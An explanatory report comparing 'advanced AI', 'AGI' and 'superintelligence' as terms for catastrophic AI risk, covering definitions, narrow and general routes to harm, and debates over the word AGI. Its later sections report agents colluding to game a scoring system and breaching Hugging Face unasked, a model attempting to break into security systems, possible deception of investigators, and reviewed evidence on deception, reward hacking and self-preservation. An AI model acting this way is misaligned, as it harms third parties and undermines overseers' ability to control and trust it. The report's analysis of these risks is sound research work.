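# "Advanced AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" as terms for discussing catastrophic risk from AI

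## What do "advanced AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean?

"Advanced AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are names for highly capable artificial intelligence, and in many uses for systems that nobody has yet built. Researchers, companies, campaigners and governments use all three when they discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Advanced AI means AI of high capability, with no fixed level that a system must reach. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which are tasks of thinking as opposed to physical work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The terms overlap, and some writers swap one for another, but the choice between them changes what a warning claims. Take one sentence about risk, written with each term in turn:

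- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within twenty years.
- AGI could cause a catastrophe within twenty years.
- Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within twenty years.

The claim about advanced AI covers the widest set of systems. A program that can only design viruses could make it true, but that program would not count towards the claim about AGI, however many people died, because it lacks breadth. The AGI claim also depends on the forecast that someone could build such a broad system within twenty years. The superintelligence claim depends on an even more demanding forecast, and it excludes disasters caused by a system only as capable as a good human professional.

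Every superintelligence would also be an AGI, and every AGI would be an advanced AI. Anyone who accepts the sentence about superintelligence therefore has to accept the other two, but someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still accept the sentence about advanced AI. A ban on building advanced AI would also cover AGI and superintelligence, so it would stop far more projects than a ban on building superintelligence alone.

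Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. Loss of control happens when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* for a range of cases, from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it. The briefing also lists systemic risks, so misuse and loss of control are not the only kinds of risk.

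### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. As METR quotes him, he described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take the place of a human mind in nearly any part of industry or warfare. Later definitions tend to focus on either the comparison to the brain or the ability to do human work.

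The name spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". According to the passage of Goertzel's account quoted in *A note on AGI as concept* (2022), he did not love the phrase but soon preferred it to the alternatives. He takes credit for spreading the term but not for coining it.

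OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave what is probably the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, people could still be better at some of the work that someone would pay for, but a tool that needs a person at every step wouldn't count as AGI. OpenAI has also used a looser wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page about the company's mission, describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or the economy.

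OpenAI's more recent language is even looser. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI, and he also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". Euronews (2026) described the document as a move away from AGI and towards a broader rollout of the company's technology.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a survey of the field's vocabulary, lists in its appendix nineteen definitions of AGI based on the tasks it can perform and three based on its economic weight. Some require AGI to perform every task that a human can do, others "a wide range" of tasks, and one mentions only a satisfactory level of performance. A few people have applied the term to existing programs solely because of their breadth. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives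 the example of Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many different tasks, but adds that most people who use the term also expect at least human-level competence. Other definitions measure AGI by graded levels of performance, by profits or by economic growth.

### Superintelligence

The idea of a machine far above human ability is older than the name AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Later writers adopted the phrase, and the argument is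 still associated with the concept. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not present it only as a threat.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its present name and wording. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and gives social skills, wisdom and creativity in science as examples. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual could. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example,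 nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's later and more widely quoted definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requires that an intellect "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This version compares the intellect with humans in general rather than with the best human brains, though "greatly" still sets a high bar. AISafety.info ranks superintelligence as by far the highest bar among the common terms, but notes that AI might clear it soon after the lower ones if there were an intelligence explosion. Other definitions in Maas's list differ mostly in how far above humans they place the system. One requires a system dramatically more capable than AGI, and another describes a gap like the one between people and insects.

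These definitions distinguish AGI from superintelligence, since a system could match a competent adult in every area without greatly exceeding anyone. However, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that writers often treat AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as interchangeable. They reserve "ultraintelligence" for a system that can also improve its own architecture. Good inferred this ability from his definition but did not make it part of the definition. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as two names for one thing, which it defines in words close to Bostrom's. Euronews, in its report on OpenAI, spelled out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence".

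### Advanced AI, general-purpose AI and frontier AI

"Advanced AI" is more an ordinary phrase than a technical term. AISafety.info describes it as any AI much more powerful than current AI, and adds that people sometimes use it as a loose placeholder for AGI, superintelligence and similar terms. Maas uses it as an umbrella term in his title, for systems that are sophisticated, highly capable or able to transform society. A system needs only one of these traits to qualify.

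Writers who define "advanced AI" disagree about whether it must be general. Of the two definitions in Maas's appendix, one covers systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than existing ones, explicitly including systems that aren't general. The other covers systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". The virus-designing program from the opening example could be advanced AI only under the first definition. In this report, advanced AI does not have to be general, and anyone who uses the term has to say what "advanced" means.

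Two related terms apply to systems that already exist. General-purpose AI means AI that can perform many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. Today's large language models qualify, since the requirements are much lower than for AGI. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time or, in some definitions, models that could have dangerous capabilities.

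### Maas's four kinds of definition

Maas reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms and found four kinds, which differ in what they focus on. He did not try to choose the best one, because people define AI for different purposes (to build it, to study its effects or to regulate it), and a definition that serves one purpose may serve another badly.

Definitions by form describe what the system is like: whether it has a mind, acts autonomously, resembles a human or works across many domains. Definitions by path describe how developers could build it. Maas distinguishes at least eleven paths, including training existing kinds of model with ever more computing power, simulating a human brain in detail, and starting from a "seed AI" that improves itself. Definitions by effect describe how AI changes society, whatever the technology behind it, often by comparison with electricity or the industrial revolution.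 Definitions by critical capability specify particular things a system can do or enable, whatever its design. Maas sorts these capabilities into eight domains, from economic, legal and scientific ones to those that are outright hazardous.

The terms fall into his scheme as follows.

| Term | Kind of definition | What decides whether a system counts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Form | It can do many distinct tasks, or people can adapt it to do them |
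| AGI, in most wordings | Form | It performs at human level or above across a wide range of tasks |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Effect on society | It outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| Superintelligence | Form | It greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains |
| Transformative AI | Effect on society | It brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
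| Frontier AI, by computing power | Path | Its training took more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations |
| Frontier AI, by capability | Critical capability | It matches or exceeds the best existing models, or it could have dangerous capabilities |
| Advanced AI | Critical capability | It is substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than existing systems |

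Some terms appear under more than one heading because a small change of wording can move a definition from one kind to another. OpenAI's definition of AGI is listed apart from the others because it is based on performance in the economy. Maas lists one definition of superintelligence under both form and effect. It adds that the system must be able to bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances much faster than people are used to. The table leaves out this second entry for superintelligence. Maas lists "advanced AI" under hazards based on the definition that mentions danger. The other definition, "highly capable and general purpose", would fit just as well under form.

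The four kinds also call for different evidence. Before a company trains a large new model, its engineers can calculate how much computation the training will use. Testers need a model to test before they can find out whether it is general, or whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon. Economists and historians could determine whether it transforms society only after people had used it widely.

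### Relative terms, thresholds and matters of degree

Maas's scheme sorts terms by subject matter. The terms also differ in their logic, and much of the argument over AGI and its rival terms depends on that difference.

"Frontier", in its most common sense, is a relative term. Maas records definitions of a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it has long since lost that status because newer models surpassed it. Under these definitions, some models are always at the frontier, however weak or strong they are.

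AGI is an absolute threshold. A system qualifies if it performs at human level across the required range, and the release of a better system next year doesn't change whether it qualifies. Superintelligence is also an absolute threshold, but a higher one. Because these thresholds stay fixed, people can ask when AI will cross them and can use phrases such as "before AGI" and "after AGI". The phrase "before the frontier" doesn't make sense in the same way, because the frontier moves whenever a more capable system is released.

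"Increasingly advanced" describes a matter of degree, with no threshold that AI crosses on a particular date. The choice of term also changes the meaning of a warning. "The danger begins with AGI" ties the risk to a particular moment, so people can reply that the moment is far off. "Frontier models carry the most risk" ties it to whichever systems are newest. "The danger grows as AI becomes more advanced" makes the risk a matter of degree, and leaves open how fast it grows and how great it already is.

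These are different ways of speaking, and the same facts can support more than one of them. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines several levels of AI up to superintelligence but describes them as points along continuous spectra rather than sharp divisions. A threshold for AGI is therefore a chosen point on a continuum. "Frontier" can also become a threshold term if its definition uses a fixed number of operations or a stated dangerous capability instead of a comparison with other systems.

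"Advanced" can be a relative term, a matter of degree or a threshold. It is relative when it means "much more powerful than current AI", so what it covers changes as current AI improves. It is a matter of degree when it means "highly capable". It becomes a threshold when a writer ties it to a test score or a named capability.

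## Does a catastrophe require a general system?

Some of the disasters under discussion don't seem to need a general system, so people new to the subject sometimes ask why anyone warns about AGI instead of advanced AI. One reply is that a narrower system could do a lot of harm, but an AI able to threaten human survival would probably need fairly general abilities, above all the ability to automate invention. The term "AGI" would then cover roughly the systems that matter, but if this reply is wrong, a warning about AGI leaves out part of the danger.

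The reply only partly addresses the question, because the question is about risk from AI in general and the reply is about human survival. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. A system far too narrow to end humanity could still cause harm on that scale.

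### Why generality might be necessary

McAleese (2022) briefly makes the argument for generality in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He suggests that an AI might need a deep understanding of many fields, as humans have, before it could carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. For example, an AI that wants to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology might have to read scientific papers, plan and carry out experiments, interpret the results and predict how people will behave. An AI that was very good at chemistry but bad at predicting people might build the machines but fail to stop inspectors from taking them.

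Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system that set out to destroy or permanently overpower humanity would meet resistance, because people would try to stop it once they noticed.
2. To overcome that resistance, and to keep power afterwards, the system would have to plan far ahead, persuade or deceive people, do research and adapt when something went wrong.
3. It would need all of these abilities together, since people could exploit whichever one it lacked.
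4. A system with all of these abilities is, for practical purposes, a general one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the abilities have to be combined. Suppose a program could break into any computer but do nothing else. It might shut down a power grid, but engineers would disconnect the affected machines and restart the grid by hand. If the program couldn't foresee this or respond to it, it would cause a terrible blackout but wouldn't take over. Research ability is especially important to the argument because a system that can do research might acquire abilities it started without. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes the automation of scientific research among the definitions of AGI and related targets that forecasters use.

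Nobody has tested the argument, and McAleese writes only that an AI "might need" these abilities. Even if every step holds, the argument supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe requires a "fairly general" system, which is a lower bar than AGI. A system could plan, persuade, do research and adapt well enough to defeat human opposition, yet fail at many everyday office tasks. Such a mixture is plausible, since Sarma and colleagues think AI capabilities may stay "jagged", meaning exceptional in some domains and poor in others.

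The argument also assumes that the AI acts alone and that people resist it. But people who want to cause a catastrophe can supply the abilities their AI lacks, and people who trust an AI may give it power it would otherwise have to seize.

### Catastrophes that need only narrow systems

Some writers think a catastrophe does not require a general system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become a source of existential risk without being human-level, general or superintelligent, though it claims only that human extinction this way is "conceivable". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how narrow AI could indirectly lead to existential catastrophe, without assuming that anyone ever builds AGI.

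The clearest case is a tool for designing weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. It could not plan an attack or deceive anyone, and it didn't need to, because an attacker would do those things.

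The attacker would still have to do a great deal to kill anyone with a list of molecules. Hendrycks and colleagues also recount the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic liquid, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Thirteen people died. The attack is evidence that some groups want mass death, but also that a group with that aim and a chemical weapon may still fail to cause it.

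Pathogens are more worrying because they spread by themselves. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, according to figures that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. They also cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the risk grows in proportion to that number. A narrow design tool could add to the risk by helping experts make something worse than they could today, while a chatbot that explains laboratory methods could increase the number of people able to make a pathogen at all. The chatbot is general-purpose AI, but it doesn't need to be close to AGI to do this.

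Hendrycks and colleagues worry that competing armed forces will hand more and more decisions to AI, until an accident escalates before any human can intervene. They describe a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 while US warships dropped small depth charges near it. Its crew did not know whether a world war had started. The captain and the political officer both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it.

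Hendrycks and colleagues use the story to show how much has depended on luck. The story also suggests that a machine would need little ability to start a nuclear war. A competent student could write a program that fires the torpedo whenever it detects explosions nearby, and that program would have fired. Such a system is dangerous because of the authority people give it, so even the word "advanced" may not cover it.

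Mass surveillance might cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could use AI for surveillance and censorship to make its hold on power irreversible, and they count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe because humanity could not recover from it. Software that recognises faces or flags forbidden opinions can be quite narrow. But this is a less convincing example than the design tool, because the regime has to last. A government that wanted to rule forever would have to cope with new technologies, rivals and disloyal officials, so some of the reasons for thinking a takeover needs general abilities also apply here. Human officials could supply those abilities while they stayed loyal.

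People may find the narrow cases unconvincing because they picture an existential catastrophe as one sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) reports that discussion usually focuses on decisive, large-scale events caused by AGI or superintelligence, and contrasts these with existential risks that accumulate. Surveillance could accumulate in this way, with each new camera or database making resistance a little harder.

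Someone who stresses generality can answer that a world full of dangerous narrow systems would probably go on to build AGI, which would then be the greater threat. That may be true, and it is a reason to worry more about AGI, but it doesn't make the narrow systems safe.

### Many narrow services acting together

The engineer Eric Drexler raised a different objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He criticised the habit of imagining very capable AI as a single mind that pursues goals rationally. He proposed instead a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI develops as a growing collection of services. Sotala (2020) explains that a service performs some task within limits on its resources, its time and the results it delivers. Superintelligent translation would count as a service, even though it would require understanding engineering, history and science.

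*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a simple version of Drexler's model, in which one service provides a picture of the world, another makes plans and a third makes decisions. Each service's output feeds into others, and some services can develop and train new ones. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but the whole collection can be very competent. On this account, Drexler's main safety concern is the large collection, not a single agent.

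Drexler's model places generality in the collection of AI systems rather than in any individual system. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that the word "comprehensive" in the model's name "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an AGI agent, and in his model agents are only one kind of product. Planning, persuasion, research and adaptation could all be available in a world where no single AI system had more than one of them. Something would still have to combine them for a harmful purpose, and that could be a person, a company or another piece of software.

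Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since developed the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety*, keeping the word AGI. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In their example, one agent produces a financial report by giving the search for market news to a second agent, the reading of company filings to a third and the data analysis to a fourth, then combining the results into a summary that none of them could have produced alone. The researchers expect cost to encourage this arrangement, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks.

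General capability might then build up slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise it immediately. They propose judging the whole network by whether it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range to count as general. Bostrom was stricter about collectives and did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. So Tomašev and colleagues could call a network an AGI when others would not. Testing each agent separately could miss what the agents can do together.

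Neither of these papers describes an existing patchwork AGI, and the technology has not developed quite as Drexler pictured it. In a review of *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, he judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", but admitted that language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. Specialised products can now come from a general model, instead of general ability coming from specialised parts, so the system behind a narrow product may still be general. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announces a model trained to find exploitable flaws in software. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that it is a version of Astra, OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model.

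### Which systems the three terms cover

When the purpose is to warn about AI that could cause a catastrophe, a term is over-inclusive if it covers systems that couldn't cause one, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that could. The table compares six kinds of system, using the broad sense of "advanced AI" that doesn't require generality.

| System | Advanced AI? | AGI? | Superintelligence? | Route to catastrophe | Where the terms fail |
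|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for designing toxins or pathogens | Yes | No | No | Misuse, through poisoning or a pandemic | "AGI" and "superintelligence" are under-inclusive |
| Automated system for launching weapons | Only if it is highly capable | No | No | A war that starts before people can intervene | All three can be under-inclusive |
| Mass-surveillance system | Only if it is highly capable | No | No | Misuse, through a permanent hold on power | All three can be under-inclusive |
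| Network of specialised services | Yes, if the network is highly capable | Perhaps, if people judge the whole network | Disputed | Misuse or loss of control | "AGI" is under-inclusive if people judge each service alone |
| General system at human level | Yes | Yes | No | Misuse, or loss of control if it pursues goals of its own | "Superintelligence" is under-inclusive, and "AGI" is over-inclusive for loss of control if the system has no goals of its own |
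| Superintelligent agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse or loss of control | None of the terms misses it |

Of the three terms, "advanced AI" covers the widest range of dangerous systems, but it also covers many harmless ones. A weather model that beat every existing forecast would be advanced AI, but it wouldn't pose a catastrophic risk. Someone who hears "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe" can't tell from the term alone whether the speaker means the weather model, a system that designs weapons, or both.

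"AGI" can also cover too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could be an AGI under an economic definition, because it does most kinds of paid work well, and still be unable to pursue goals independently. Such a system might be very useful to a criminal, but it would be unlikely to escape human control. Most definitions of AGI mention only the breadth of a system's abilities, not its independence.

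### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face breach

Two events in 2026 make it possible to compare the terms with real systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists them as separate developments that had underscored the growing risks of "increasingly capable AI systems". That phrase describes a degree of capability and does not depend on whether any system is an AGI.

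On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on how many other things the model can do.

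OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, which usually means that a model has already seen the test material, so it also built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a web browser's protected area and ran commands on the underlying computer. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they show that Astra has a dangerous capability but don't show that it would cause a catastrophe.

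Astra is a general-purpose model, not a narrow system, and its broad knowledge may well help it to find flaws. But the case shows that a company can identify a serious danger, delay a release and restrict access without first deciding whether its model is an AGI, and people disagree about whether Astra is one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that OpenAI planned for harm both from malicious users and from the model taking unauthorised actions. The same capability can therefore matter for both misuse and loss of control.

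The other event was the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had been testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously, on cybersecurity problems that were sometimes impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They delegated work to one another to find out how to exploit the automated scoring, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to carry out.

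The agents resembled Drexler's collection of services in that they divided up the work and the harm came from the group, but they were not narrow. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was capable enough in other areas that investigators later relied on it to search the records of the incident. The breach therefore supports the point that safety can depend on what a group of AI systems does together, but it is much weaker evidence that a group of narrow systems could cause similar harm.

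The investigators considered the breach more than a technical fault. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the independent report on it, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is a personal impression, and no agreed scale exists to check it against. The agents were trying to succeed on a test, not to control the world, and they started from a task that involved hacking. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them in its analysis, which further weakens the evidence.

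### Misuse

Sarma and colleagues write that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition." They name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where a system that falls short of general intelligence could pose significant risks. Their report is a synthesis of published work and includes no experiment to test the claim. But the design tool from 2022 fits the claim well, because the tool designed deadly chemicals and was nowhere near AGI under any of the definitions they list.

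Astra fits the claim only if it isn't an AGI. If it is, a critical hacking ability and AGI arrived in the same model. But anyone who considers Astra an AGI still has to account for earlier systems. In February, OpenAI treated a less capable model as High risk in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach before Astra's release.

A catastrophe caused by misuse does not require a general system. The human attacker can choose the target, make the plan, recruit helpers and change course, so the AI only needs to provide the skill the attacker lacks. A warning about misuse that mentions only AGI therefore misses dangerous systems that could come before it. Generality still increases the risk, because a more general system could replace more of the people involved and help less skilled attackers.

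It is less clear that misuse of a narrow system could cause human extinction. A pathogen would have to reach isolated populations and spread despite every attempt to contain it, and attackers might need a much more capable system to plan for that. Hendrycks and colleagues think engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, but the examples they give, such as the Black Death and COVID-19, left most people alive. The argument that a catastrophe doesn't require AGI is therefore stronger for events that kill millions than for human extinction.

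### Loss of control

The evidence on loss of control is harder to read. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it. For each study, three of the reviewers judged whether the test really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. If a study failed badly on any of these questions, they called its evidence "speculative". If it raised mostly moderate concerns, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the result pointed. They then combined the studies and reached these verdicts:

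- **Weakly plausible:** strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation), persuasion, self-preservation and agency.
- **Weakly implausible:** situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.
- **Speculative:** autonomous replication, where the only two studies pointed in opposite directions.

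The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The main weakness was realism, since no study gave strong reason to think its results would hold in ordinary use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out Astra and the agents that breached Hugging Face.

Uuk and colleagues treat generality as one part of agency, alongside autonomy and the complexity of a system's goals, but they do not test whether loss of control requires it. Their review covers general-purpose AI and does not compare it with narrow systems. They also assess each property separately, without modelling how the properties work together. Their review therefore can't confirm or refute the argument for generality, which is that planning, persuasion, research and adaptation are dangerous together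 in a way that none of them is alone.

In the Hugging Face breach, unlike in the studies, the agents harmed a real company outside the test. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's normal safeguards switched off, tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs in a later simulation of the test. Astra never tried. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, so the reviewers' doubts about realism apply to them as well. The breach shows that agents can act together outside their instructions, but it doesn't show that they could have kept going once people tried to stop them.

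Whether loss of control requires a general system depends on how people lose control. An AI that fights to take power and keep it would probably need a broad set of abilities, either in one system or spread across a group, because its opponents could exploit any obvious gap. This is a persuasive argument that the AI would have to be fairly general, though not necessarily AGI. The argument is much weaker where people give up control themselves, because a system that already has power doesn't need the skills to seize it. Uuk and colleagues leave out these passive cases, in which people delegate decisions because of competition or trust until they can no longer oversee them effectively. An automated weapon that fires on a false alarm would need even fewer abilities, and people would lose control of it for only a few minutes, but that could be long enough to start a nuclear war.

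## What speaks for and against naming AGI as the danger?

Much of the dispute over "AGI" is about the effects of using the term. A term that misses some dangerous systems can still be the best one for a public argument, for instance because people already know it. Even an accurate term can do harm if it makes readers lose interest or helps companies raise money.

Maas's survey, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, gives one reason to take them seriously. It cites a study by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. They suggest that the second kind of definition may prime policymakers to think about future threats. But someone who already worries about future threats may also prefer a definition that mentions humans.

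### The case for the word

The simplest argument for "AGI" is that the term is already familiar, so campaigners don't have to teach readers a new one. The leading companies also use it themselves. Maas adds that it brings to mind properties such as autonomy and human-likeness, which people grasp without technical training. He also sees a drawback in this, because people may misunderstand an ambiguous term that feels easy to understand.

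The term "AGI" also directs attention to systems that do not yet exist, so debate can begin before anyone builds one. Governments that respond only to the latest model or accident will always be late. As Maas admits, this is a benefit only if such systems are feasible and fairly near. But governments can prepare without certainty, just as a city can build a flood barrier without knowing when the next flood will come. The term also doesn't specify a method, so the debate need not start again if developers abandon language models.

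Maas's accountability argument should appeal even to people who think AGI is a fantasy. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI. The public has a right to question what powerful companies are aiming at, and it can't easily do so without naming the aim. Suppose a company announced that it would flood a valley to make a reservoir. The residents could demand an explanation even if every independent engineer expected the dam to fail, because the company would be buying land and felling trees in the meantime. Similarly, people can ask whether they want AGI at all, whether they would prefer a different use of the technology, and what guarantees they should demand first.

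This argument supports sentences such as "These companies are trying to build AGI and should explain how they will keep it safe." It does not support "AGI will probably kill us", which needs separate evidence that AGI is possible and that it would be dangerous.

### How company leaders use the word

The accountability argument works only while companies say they are pursuing AGI. OpenAI has said so since its 2018 charter. According to a Forbes headline cited in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, Altman claimed in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. His 2026 statement of principles kept AGI in the company's mission but left the term undefined, so critics now have less to hold him to.

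Google DeepMind still uses the term "AGI", including in its researchers' 2025 paper on patchwork AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes the company's definition from the same year: "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It also quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at all tasks. These standards differ a good deal. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to equal humans at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them at most valuable work, and the usage Suleyman describes allows no exceptions.

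Views of the term are more mixed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Hendrix (2025) noted in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that experts there and at Meta quibble with it. The AI Now Institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the image of "geniuses in a data center" in an October 2024 essay. According to Fletcher and Khan, his co-founder Ben Mann said in 2025 that he preferred "transformative AI". Mann would measure it with an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. He would call AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI.

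A company can therefore avoid the word "AGI" and still pursue the same goal. Fletcher and Khan point out that Mann's test, like OpenAI's charter, measures AI by the paid work it can do. Critics who attack only companies that say "AGI" might excuse Anthropic for building much the same thing, so the accountability argument works best when they quote each company's own description of its goal.

Fletcher and Khan call these definitions "political instruments". In their view, a company's wording directs attention to certain abilities, legitimizes its business model and helps determine when regulators or investors can demand proof. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into their contract, which gave both a commercial interest in its meaning.

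### AGI as a goal for researchers

Some critics object to AGI as an aim, whatever name people give to the danger. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should not steer by one distant goal. They describe six "traps" in the setting of research goals, all of which existed already and all of which, they say, talk of AGI makes worse:

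- In the illusion of consensus, people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim that nobody has stated precisely.
- Researchers present the choice of goal as purely technical, although deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves social and ethical judgements.
- In the "goal lottery", money or luck makes a goal popular when its merits don't justify it.
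- "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom AI will affect, and experts from other disciplines, have too little say in what researchers pursue.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them and let a wider range of people help choose them. They accept that they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. But they argue that many supporters like AGI because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the word now has a cultural weight that no definition can remove, which lets people attach utopian or dystopian qualities to AGI to support their own calls for power and resources.

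Most of these objections don't apply to someone who only wants to warn about AGI, since saying "nobody should build AGI" doesn't make it a research goal. But the illusion of consensus can affect a warning too, because a thousand people could sign a statement against AGI with different machines in mind. The point about cultural weight also applies, since AGI can attract money and influence whether it is presented as frightening or wonderful.

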